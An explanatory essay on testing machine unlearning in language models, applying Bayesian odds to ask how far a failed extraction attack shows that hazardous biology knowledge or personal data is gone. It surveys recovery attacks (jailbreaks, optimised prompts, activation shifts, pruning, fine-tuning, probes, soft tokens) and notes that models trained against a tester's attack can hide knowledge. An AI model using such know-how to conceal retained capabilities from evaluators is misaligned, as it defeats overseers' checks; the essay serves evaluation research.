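# How much a failed attempt to extract knowledge from a language model shows that the knowledge is gone

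## Removing knowledge from a model, and testing whether it is gone

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds or shows certain knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply it mainly to dangerous technical knowledge and personal data. To check whether it worked, testers usually attack the model to try to extract the knowledge. If an attack recovers nothing, they have to judge how strongly that shows the knowledge is gone.

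### What it means for a model to hold a fact

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the training text. If that text mentions often enough that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, training will make "Boardwalk" a likely continuation in the right context. Saying that a model holds a fact means little more than that its weights carry information about the answer and that some way of using them gets it out. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that knowledge is spread across many weights, which it shares with other knowledge. A fact therefore has no entry of its own to look up and delete, and removing it can damage others that share its weights.

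A model can also hold a fact and fail to produce it, even when nobody has tried to hide anything. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ordinary models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model saw the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and a fact counted as encoded if the model usually supplied the missing words. The models were then asked plain questions about the same facts, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without working through intermediate steps. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis first played but fail to name the band that first played at that club. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge, even in an ordinary model.

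### Why developers want knowledge out

Developers usually defend against dangerous requests by training the model to refuse them. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets around the refusal training, can bring it out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for unlearning because a jailbroken model cannot reveal hazardous knowledge it lacks. This is a good argument, but it depends on the knowledge having left the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes unlearning algorithms as ways to "suppress" abilities related to biological threats. It says they make models substantially safer, but that doing this robustly has been hard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists more robust removal among the work still to do.

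Personal data raises the same problem. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that it does not define how to test a trained model for leftover influence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that a company owes the person who asked for deletion some evidence that it happened. Training a new model without the data would be the cleanest solution, but current models are so large that doing this for every request costs too much.

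### Removal and suppression

The forget set is the facts or texts that a developer wants to remove from a model, and the retain set is what the model should still know. Many unlearning methods train the model to do worse on the forget set while training it normally on the retain set to preserve its other knowledge. Others, such as RMU, which came out of the WMDP work, disrupt the model's internal computation when it processes text on the subject to be forgotten. Tiwary and colleagues describe the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set.

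Unlearning may target a few particular records or a whole subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) treats these cases separately, because erasing a subject such as hazardous biology may take a much broader change to the weights than erasing a handful of invented biographies.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between removing and suppressing knowledge with the example of Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau. Suppose his birthplace is in the forget set, and after unlearning the model says he was born in Berlin. The knowledge may have been removed, meaning that it can no longer be derived from the weights (later sections define this formally). Given Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin as options, such a model would assign each about the same probability. Alternatively, the knowledge may have been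 suppressed, meaning that the weights still link Wattenbach to Rantzau but unlearning has trained the model to give a wrong answer. This model may well answer yes if asked whether he was born in Rantzau. Asking where he was born cannot distinguish the two cases, because the answer is "Berlin" in both.

A model can fail to give information when asked and still contain nearly all of it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model gave nonsense when asked for postcodes and received a perfect score for forgetting them. A different method of reading answers from the model's word scores recovered 97% of the postcodes.

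### The families of recovery attack

A recovery attack is any attempt to make an unlearned model show knowledge it should have lost. Input-space attacks change only the input text. Tampering attacks change the model's weights or the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five input-space attacks and six tampering attacks against 65 unlearned models.

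Rephrasing the questions is the attack that takes the least effort, and it tests whether the forgetting depends on the form of the question. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a model that two other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On the test the two researchers designed, which gives high scores to text full of Potter-specific terms, the model scored 77% below the original. On trivia questions, it did about as well as the original. But most of the apparent forgetting carried over when the prompts were translated into Spanish and Russian.

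Optimised prompts hand the rewording to a search algorithm, which adjusts a string of text until correct answers become more likely. Here the test is whether any wording at all reaches the knowledge, and no search can cover more than a sliver of the possibilities: there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or word fragments) than particles in the known universe, as Che and colleagues note. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that adversarial attacks could not recover what their method had unlearned. RMU then gave way to hand-written jailbreaks after holding up against many automated ones, according to Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

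A tester with access to the model's internals can shift its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, instead of searching for a prompt that works. This tests whether the knowledge is still there behind a block that ordinary text does not get past. If unlearning works by disrupting the computation whenever biology comes up, shifting the activations in the right direction may undo the disruption.

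Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, makes sense as a way to recover knowledge only if unlearning left the old knowledge in place and added something small on top. Shankar and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened. Between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights carried the whole effect of unlearning, and pruning those weights restored at least 10 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions for every method tested.

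Fine-tuning, or further training on a modest amount of material, can be used as an attack to test whether a small change to the weights undoes the forgetting. But the tester may be teaching the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrain the unlearned model on 628 facts from the forget set and then question it on 157 others. Any accuracy above the guessing rate on those 157 must come from something still in the weights.

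A probe is a small separate program that learns to read answers from a model's activations without changing the model. It tests whether knowledge appears in the computation, even if it never reaches the output. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when something inside it ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any measure taken from outside. On easy Harry Potter questions, Lynch and colleagues could use probes to read the answer from the unlearned model as accurately as from the original. But a probe can read only what the model computes for a given question. Deeb and Roger observe that probes on RMU models did badly, while jailbreaks on the same kind of model succeeded.

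A newer approach examines the overall pattern of a model's internal states. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compared the internal states for each question with those for a version that left out the identifying names. In all ten models, the differences clustered in similar directions for Harry Potter and scattered for invented authors. The researchers needed invented authors because nobody can directly observe what a model knows, a limitation that every test of unlearning has to work around.

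### Four-option questions and the 25% line

Researchers usually score attempts to extract hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry written by specialists. The questions cover precursors to dangerous information and closely related material, so that publishing them does little harm. Li and colleagues gave the total as 4,157, but *ICCU* (2026), an unlearning paper that uses the set, reports 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology.

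Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. Some papers, such as *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026), instead report the share of wrong answers, which is 75% on average for blind guessing. In Che and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70% on the biology questions before unlearning. The best version from each of eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%. A recovery attack tries to raise the score again.

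Over 1,273 questions, random guessing gives a score within about 2.4 percentage points of the 25% expected by chance 95% of the time. Over 100 questions, the margin is about 8.5 points, so guessing could easily produce a score of 32%. Testers therefore need to agree on a threshold before the attack. If the score after the attack is not above that threshold, the outcome is a null result.

A model can score 25% on four-option questions because it lacks the knowledge or because it is too damaged to write a sentence. One of the eight methods brought the biology score down to exactly 25%, but the model's score on a test of open-ended conversation also fell, from 0.78 to 0.13. To detect such damage, testers also measure performance on general material. The expected chance score can also be wrong. Gulati and Wunder used a privacy test on which a model with no trace of a record should score 0.5.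 A model they retrained without the records in question scored 0.257 because the comparison records were poorly matched. With better-matched records, the score rose to 0.523. On four-option questions, a model that lacks the fact but has decent general knowledge is more likely to score above 25% than below it, because it can rule out an implausible option.

### Odds and Bayes' rule

Odds are another way to write a probability. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is 1 to 1, and 75% is 3 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one.

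Suppose a woman is at home on three evenings out of four. Before looking at her house, a neighbour should put the odds that she is in at 3 to 1. These are the prior odds. Then the neighbour sees that her window is dark. When she is in, the window is dark one evening in five, because she goes to bed early. When she is out, it is dark four evenings in five, because now and then she leaves a light on. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false: here 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter. Bayes' rule gives the new odds, known as the posterior odds:

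posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Three times one quarter is three quarters, so the odds are now 3 to 4 that she is in, a probability of about 43%. Counting evenings gives the same answer. Out of 100 evenings, she is in on 75, and the window is dark on 15 of those. She is out on the other 25, and the window is dark on 20 of those. So she is in on 15 of the 35 dark evenings.

The starting odds matter as much as the observation. Gulati and Wunder apply the same rule to a detector for deleted records when only one record in 101 has been deleted, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. If the detector flags 90% of deleted records and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 18, but the posterior odds are only 18 to 100. About 85% of the flags would be false alarms.

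Now suppose a developer has used unlearning to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a language model. Shankar and colleagues found no method that achieves true forgetting in the families they reviewed, and *Leak@k* reports that almost all methods fail once a tester samples answers repeatedly. An assessor who knows this might begin with a 90% probability that the knowledge is still in the weights, which gives prior odds of 9 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.1). A tester then attacks the model, and its score on the biology questions stays at 25%. The assessor now has to decide how far this result should move the odds.

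## When failing to find something is evidence that it is absent

How far a failed attack should move the odds depends on how likely it was to fail if the model still held the knowledge, and how likely if it did not. Detection power, s, is the probability that the attack succeeds on a model that still holds the knowledge. The false recovery rate, f, is the probability that it appears to succeed on a model that does not, for instance through lucky guesses. Both take some work to estimate, but suppose for now that s is 0.8 and f is 0.05.

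### The formula for a null result

An attack either beats the agreed threshold or falls short of it. If the model still holds the knowledge, the attack falls short with probability 1 − s, the miss probability. If the knowledge is gone, it falls short with probability 1 − f. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a null result, and Bayes' rule becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

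In the example, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. The odds that the knowledge is still present therefore fall from 9:1 to about 1.9:1, a probability of 65%.

Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 900 still hold the knowledge and 100 have lost it. The attack fails on 180 of the 900 and 95 of the 100, so 180 of the 275 failures come from models that still hold the knowledge. Although the attack succeeds on four out of five models that hold the knowledge, a model on which it fails is still more likely than not to hold it.

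Doctors interpret a negative test the same way. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* gives the ratio as (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, which corresponds to s, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, which corresponds to 1 − f.

The table starts from 9 to 1 each time and changes only the attack.

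| s | f | Odds after a null result | Probability after a null result | Odds after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.7 to 1 | 83% | 90 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | 144 to 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 to 1 | 32% | 171 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% | 891 to 1 |

If a test almost always reports the knowledge when it is present (s near 1) and almost never does when it is absent (f near 0), a single null result can turn a strong belief that the knowledge is present into a strong belief that it is gone. When s equals f, a null result is equally likely whether the knowledge is present or absent, so it is no evidence either way, however much effort the tester put in.

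*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) describes an experiment that came close to that second limit. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then trained copies to stop giving the cities of 48 of them. In some copies, Kaleem froze the lower layers during this second step, so those layers computed exactly what they had before and still held the facts. Other copies were never trained on the 48 people. If someone took one person's score from each kind of copy and guessed that the better score came from the copy with the hidden facts, they would be right 51–58% of the time using direct or paraphrased questions, compared with 50% by chance. The direct questions were bound to do badly, because Kaleem chose the point in training at which the copies had stopped answering them. The paraphrases were a fairer test but did hardly any better. If a model fails to answer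 questions like these, an assessor who began at odds of 9 to 1 should stay close to 9 to 1.

### Why a success moves the odds further

When the attack succeeds, the likelihood ratio is s / f. In the example this is 16, which raises the odds to 144 to 1, a probability of 99.3%. A failure divides the odds by only 4.75.

The success is stronger evidence than the failure, even though it adds only 9 percentage points and the failure takes away 25. It adds less because a probability of 90% leaves little room to rise. Starting from 50%, the same success would raise the probability to 94% and the same failure would lower it to 17%.

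Suppose an attack recovers knowledge that is present with probability s, and falsely appears to recover knowledge that is absent with a lower probability f. A success is then stronger evidence than a failure exactly when the miss probability, 1 − s, is larger than f. Most attacks on language models probably meet this condition, because it is easier to make false recoveries rare than to make misses rare. For example, if a weak attack has s = 0.1 and f = 0.001, a success multiplies the odds that the knowledge is present by 100, while a failure lowers odds of 9:1 only to 8.1:1.

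The LessWrong post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* gives two everyday examples. If a bus should come every ten minutes and none has come for half an hour, the buses are probably not running today. If a suspect does not confess, that is only weak evidence of innocence, because guilty people often don't confess. Seeing a bus or hearing a confession would have been strong evidence. The post also shows that if s shrinks while s / f stays the same, a success remains just as informative, but the effect of a failure approaches zero.

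All this depends on f being small, but f is large for some attacks on unlearned models. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model and so risk re-teaching it the removed knowledge.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested an attack that uses soft tokens. A soft token is a set of numbers that the tester feeds into the model in place of a word and adjusts until the model produces the wanted text. To make the original Llama 2 model produce facts about invented authors, the attack needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens, although the model had not been trained on those facts. It needed 2.95 after the model was trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after various kinds of unlearning.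 None of these differences was statistically significant. With ten soft tokens, the researchers could also make a model produce more than 400 random characters. For this attack, s and f are both close to 1, so a success is not evidence that the model has the knowledge.

### The slogan, and a net that cannot catch small fish

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a popular saying among scientists that seems to contradict the formula. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to an 1895 dispute about stray boulders in England. Henry Howorth had suggested that Danish pirates brought some of them over as anchors. He objected that if a glacier had carried them, it should have left a bank of debris, which was missing. Thomas Sheppard replied with the saying, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued that the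 sea had never covered a certain stretch of land, because it would have left traces all over the country and there were hardly any. Bell was consistent if he thought that s was low for the debris and high for the traces of the sea.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made the general argument in 2009. It relies on the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly. Sober's main example is a search for fossils intermediate between two species. Finding one is more probable if the species share an ancestor than if they do not. Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of finding and not finding one add up to 1, so not finding one is less probable if the species share an ancestor. In *Objective evidence and absence*, a reply to Sober, Strevens calls this the "risk principle": an experiment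 that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

The slogan is therefore false as it stands whenever s is greater than f. Sober reads it charitably to mean that absence of evidence is often very weak evidence of absence. Brewer quotes him as saying that when the difference is small, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

For an extraction attempt, Sober's analysis gives only the factor of 0.21, because the law of likelihood doesn't use the prior odds of 9 to 1. This is useful in practice because two assessors with quite different priors can agree on what the attack contributed. But a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how probable it is that the knowledge is still there, which requires a prior.

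Sober also discusses an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington in which the search provides no evidence. Someone fishes in a lake with a net whose holes are so big that small fish slip through, and catches only large fish. This catch doesn't favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are large over the hypothesis that only half of them are. As long as the lake has enough large fish to fill the net, the catch would look the same under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

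A set of test questions can miss knowledge that a model still has. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that a fact may seem forgotten in one language and still be recoverable in another. If a model can produce a fact only in Russian, an English-only test is no more likely to find it than if the fact were gone. The paper concludes that passing a fixed test shows only success on that test, not that the information is broadly inaccessible. It is unclear how often this language gap matters, since the forgetting that Lynch and colleagues tested mostly held up in other languages.

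An angler can at least measure the mesh. A tester has to judge indirectly whether the attack could have reached the knowledge.

### What a failed search needs before it counts

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) sets three conditions for a failed search to lower the probability that the thing sought is present. One of his examples is a cabin in the snow with no bear tracks around it.

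The searcher must not already be certain that a bear has visited. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the knowledge remains meets this condition. One who is certain that unlearning never works has a prior probability of 1, which no test result could change, and so has no reason to commission an attack.

Tracks must also be more probable if a bear has visited than if it has not. For an extraction attempt, this means that s must exceed f. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) recalls the California politician Earl Warren's 1942 testimony about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this the most ominous sign of all. His reasoning works only if a lack of sabotage is more probable with a secret plot than without one, in which case actual sabotage would be evidence against the plot.

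After unlearning, however, an unusually poor result can be evidence of hidden knowledge. Kaleem measured the probability each model gave to the correct city. On the larger model, the natural logarithm of this probability averaged −11.4 for copies that had never seen the people and about −70 for copies with the facts hidden in frozen layers. Unlearning had trained the latter copies to rank each person's true birthplace far below other words, which nothing would train a model to do if it had never seen the person. So if the tester counts a higher probability for the right answer as a recovery, f can exceed s, and a null result should raise the odds that the knowledge is present. The tester can avoid this by also checking for scores far below those of a model that never learned the facts.

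Stephens also requires the searcher to use everything he knows. Suppose he shares the cabin with a friend who covers up bear tracks. There will be no tracks whether or not a bear came by, so their absence isn't evidence that no bear came. A developer can do the same to a tester by training the model against the attack the tester will use. The attack may have succeeded on 80% of other models that still held their knowledge, but an assessor who knows about this training can't set s to 0.8 for this one. If the training blocked the attack without removing the knowledge, s drops to about f.

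An ordinary attack on an unlearned model can meet all three conditions, and then a null result must lower the odds that the model still has the knowledge. Stephens adds that his argument does not show by how much, or whether the searcher should believe that the thing is absent. In the running example, the null result is evidence that the knowledge is gone, but the assessor should still think it is probably there.

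### Whether the numbers are only opinion

Strevens accepts that a failed search can lower the probability that something exists, and offers another reading of the slogan, that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. Objective here means, roughly, that investigators agree on the likelihoods. Everyone agrees that an expedition will find no fossil of an animal that never existed. But investigators disagree about how likely the expedition is to miss an animal that did exist, because they give different probabilities to assumptions about where it lived, how its remains might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place.

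An assessor of an unlearned model has the same trouble with s. Suppose an attack on a model that holds the knowledge succeeds with probability 0.8, or 0.05 if unlearning has blocked the route the attack uses. Ann puts the probability of a blocked route at 10%, so her s is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.725. Ben puts it at 70%, so his s is 0.275. Both use 0.05 for f and start from odds of 9 to 1 that the model holds the knowledge. After a null result, Ann's probability that it does falls to 72% and Ben's to 87%. If the attack had succeeded, their probabilities would have risen to 99% and 98%.

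Strevens describes this asymmetry. In his example, a find is conclusive whatever the value of s, because f is zero. In extraction attempts f is above zero, so people will agree on what a success shows only if they all accept that f is small. Strevens also argues that when f is not zero, the uncertain factors, such as the chance that a bone fossilises, appear in both likelihoods and cancel out. This argument helps little with extraction, because s depends on where the knowledge might be hidden, while f depends on guessing and on what the attack itself teaches the model.

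Taken strictly, the objection would mean that failed attacks could never count as scientific evidence unless they covered every possibility. Strevens calls this consequence "rather extreme" and says that he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. He also allows that objectivity comes in degrees, which seems the right way to treat unlearning tests. If assessors agree only that s lies between 0.5 and 0.9, with f at 0.05, a null result lowers their probability that the knowledge is still present from 90% to between 49% and 83%. That range is wide but still useful, and better measurements of s would narrow it.

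Kaleem's copies with frozen layers allow such a measurement, since anyone can check whether an attack finds facts that are known to be there. Probes on the last layer told these copies from the never-taught ones 81–89% of the time, by the same measure on which the questions scored 51–58%. This seems to answer Strevens only in part, because Kaleem also used the probes on models that had gone through a standard unlearning method called NPO, with no layers frozen. There the probes found little or no more than in a never-taught model, but the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than a never-taught model did. Probes that detect knowledge hidden in one way can apparently miss knowledge hidden in another. Assessors would still have to judge which reference models resemble the one they are testing, and they can disagree about that.

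Brewer describes a similar dispute among geologists about the beginning of plate tectonics, the movement of the large plates that make up the Earth's surface. Many geologists think certain rocks form only where one plate slides under another, and those rocks are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Robert Stern infers that the plates were not moving for a long stretch before then. Others reply that erosion or a hotter Earth may have destroyed the rocks. Stern answers that other traces of moving plates survive from an earlier period, about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago, so any traces from the years in between should have survived too. In effect, he estimates s from a period when he thinks the plates were moving, much as Kaleem estimates it from models that hold the facts.

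Brewer thinks a failed search deserves attention even when s is low, because it leads researchers to examine the assumptions that connect the evidence to the hypothesis. For a tester, this would mean following a null result by running the same attack on a model known to hold the knowledge. This is sensible advice, but it gives no reason to lower the odds any further before that test is run.

### Attacks nobody ran, and attacks nobody reported

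A developer may truthfully say there is no evidence that a model still holds dangerous knowledge, either because testers ran a suitable attack and it failed or because nobody attacked the model. In the first case the formula applies, but without an attack the odds stay at 9 to 1. In Stephens's bear example, someone who never looks outside will see no tracks whether or not there is a bear. The LessWrong post *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* points out the same ambiguity in "There is no evidence of Bigfoot", which could mean that explorers looked and found nothing or that nobody looked.

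An attack that breaks down halfway counts as one that was never run. Strevens similarly sets aside an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields. Some of the soft-token searches by Chen and colleagues got stuck and worked only when restarted from a different random starting point. A tester who recorded every stuck search as a null result would be applying the s of a completed attack to a much weaker one.

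If a developer ran an attack and did not publish the result, the assessor has to compare how probable that silence would be if the knowledge were present with how probable it would be if the knowledge were absent. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) gave 325 participants short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. When the politician would have liked to say yes, participants took his silence as a sign that the reform had not worked. They drew this conclusion more strongly if he was the finance minister, who would know the answer, and if the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal.

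A developer that has attacked its own model knows the result and would like to announce that the knowledge is gone. If it is more likely to stay silent when the attack succeeds than when it fails, its silence should raise the odds that the knowledge is still present to more than 9 to 1. An assessor can draw this inference only after learning that the attack took place, because outsiders can't distinguish an unreported attack from no attack.

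## What exactly is being tested: removed, or hidden in one of several ways

The odds of 9 to 1 compare "the model still holds the knowledge" with "the knowledge is gone", and both phrases need defining. "Gone" could mean that no prompt retrieves the knowledge, or that nothing in the weights depends on it any longer. A model can also hold knowledge in several ways, and an attack that works well against one may be useless against another.

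### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger define removal by considering what would have happened if the fact had been different. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, the training text had said so, and the developer had trained the model and unlearned the date in the same way. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases, though they may still differ by chance because training involves randomness.

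Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who thinks 1948 and 1949 are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. If studying the weights would reveal the right date, the mutual information is one bit. If it could give at most 90% confidence in one of the dates, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and at 60% confidence it is only 0.03. If the mutual information is zero, no way of reading the weights can identify the date more reliably than a coin toss.

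This is a demanding standard, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real model, because a fact such as the WHO's founding date has only one value. Deeb and Roger estimate it from how well a model answers questions about some forgotten facts after retraining on others. They reason that high accuracy means the mutual information must be high, while accuracy near chance means only that it is probably low.

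The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model that never saw the founding date could still rule out a date a million years ago. Skills such as coding are also hard to test this way, because they don't divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger had to filter the WMDP questions for this reason. So in the running example, "the hazardous biology knowledge" is best read as a list of specific answers that a model could not work out from general biology.

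### Other standards, and why the choice matters

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for producing a model that is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch without the forget set. Exact unlearning gives the same probability distribution over weights as retraining, while approximate unlearning keeps the distance between the two distributions below an agreed tolerance.

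The two definitions conflict when a fact in the forget set also appears elsewhere in the training data. Suppose the forget set is a batch of news articles whose facts also appear in Wikipedia, which stays in the training data. A model retrained without the articles would still know those facts, so by the retraining standard a perfectly unlearned model should know them too. An attack would recover the facts from a model that had met the standard, and f would be close to 1. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the same recovery would be a correct detection. The retraining standard suits a person who wants a particular record deleted. Deeb and Roger's definition fits dangerous biology better, because it hardly matters which document the model learned it from.

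Sun and colleagues instead test for removal by measuring the model's uncertainty. After unlearning, the model should spread probability across the possible answers as widely as a model trained without the fact. If unlearning only adds distractors, the probability moves from the right answer to a few wrong ones and the spread stays too small, so the test detects a model that now confidently gives a wrong answer such as "Berlin". But their own unlearning method trains the model to give every option the same probability, so equal probabilities afterwards may show only that this training worked.

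Many developers need a weaker guarantee than removal. If users can only type questions into a website, it may be enough that prompting can't recover the knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter test, counting unlearning as a failure if any method recovers substantial accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not strictly require removal, but they think resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and easy to overestimate.

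An assessor has to decide what counts as "present" before estimating the prior, s or f, because all three depend on that definition. A thorough search for prompts might have high power if "present" means that some prompt can get the knowledge out, but it has less power if the definition also includes knowledge that only fine-tuning can restore.

### Facts the model can work out, and facts it half knows

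A model may lose a fact but retain others that imply it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from Harry Potter. A model may lose the fact that they are siblings but retain the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The paper gives such a chain of facts the confidence of its least certain member, so if the model has 90% confidence that Arthur is Ron's father and 80% that he is Ginny's, the chain has a confidence of 80%. What the paper calls deep unlearning requires confidence in the target fact and in every chain leading to it to fall below a threshold. A chain falls below the threshold if confidence in any one of its facts does.

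Some chains support only a good guess. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning appeared to remove the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties, and that company to the building, and another model could infer the missing fact from these links. The links make the right answer more likely but don't prove it, since an owner can hire a different architect, so the mutual information is between zero and its original value.

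Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact is still present if it follows from what the weights still contain. This seems right for dangerous knowledge if the model can make the inference, because the user would get the answer either way. But a developer can't remove everything that follows from ordinary biology without removing the biology. Yoon and colleagues regard where to draw the line as a policy choice. If an assessor decides that inferable answers don't count, any that a tester gets by asking the model to reason step by step are false recoveries, which raise f.

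Knowledge can also survive for only some questions. If a model still knows the answers to 2% of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and guesses the rest, it will score 26.5% on average. That is within the range expected from guessing, although the model knows about 25 answers. If it knew 10% of the answers, it would average 32.5%, clearly above chance. So the hypothesis should specify an amount, such as "the model still holds at least a tenth of the answers". A null result then counts against that hypothesis but does not rule out that the model holds fewer.

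Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, replace the yes-or-no question with a measurement in bits. They estimate how much the internal states of the original and unlearned models, given the same text, each reveal about whether that text was in the forget set. Information found only in the original model's states counts as unlearned knowledge, while information found in both models' states counts as residual knowledge. They estimate the shared information by training a simple classifier on each model's states and requiring the two classifiers to make the same predictions.

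A Llama model had 0.41 bits of measured residual knowledge after gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set, and 0.08 bits after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits. The residual score also correlated with how well attacks worked, with a correlation of 0.60 for fine-tuning attacks on the Llama models.

These figures are rough. In the equations Goel and colleagues use, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to the information in the original model, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method, but it is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The audit also examines the model's internal states, not its weights, and measures whether a text was in the forget set, not whether the model can answer a question about it. Goel and colleagues suggest that a residual score near zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning",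 which conflicts with their own statement that the method gives a lower bound. A lower bound shows that at least that much information remains, so even a score near zero doesn't rule out a large amount that the method missed.

### Ways to keep knowledge without showing it

A hiding mechanism is a way for knowledge to stay in the weights without showing in the output. One such mechanism is an output block, where the model computes the answer internally but the last step doesn't express it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (a different paper from the one with the Toronto example). A model's last layer turns its internal state into a score for every word, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the information about a sensitive answer lies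 along a direction in the internal state that shifts all the scores almost equally, with deviations of at most ε. Under some assumptions about noise, the information that reaches the output is at most ε² times the variance of the signal along that direction. The amount in the internal state doesn't depend on ε, so if ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer however much information the internal state contains.

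The proof shows that such a block is possible, but not that unlearning creates one. To look for real cases, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder at each layer to answer questions from part of the forget set, then tested it on the rest. One test question was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

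Another way to hide knowledge is to disrupt the model's computation, as RMU does. The model may then never compute the answer, so a probe has little to detect, even if the weights that would compute the answer are almost intact.

Deeb and Roger describe a third possibility, in which unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer. Undoing the block on one fact would then leave the others hidden. They think their own retraining attack might fail on such a model.

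There is some evidence that different attacks exploit different kinds of hiding. Peleg and colleagues compared the internal states of about 45 unlearned models with the success of four attacks. Prompts containing helpful context recovered less knowledge from models whose internal states pointed in more scattered directions (a correlation of −0.51). Scatter did not have the same relationship with the success of attacks that optimised the prompt or shifted the model's activations, which varied with other features of the internal states.

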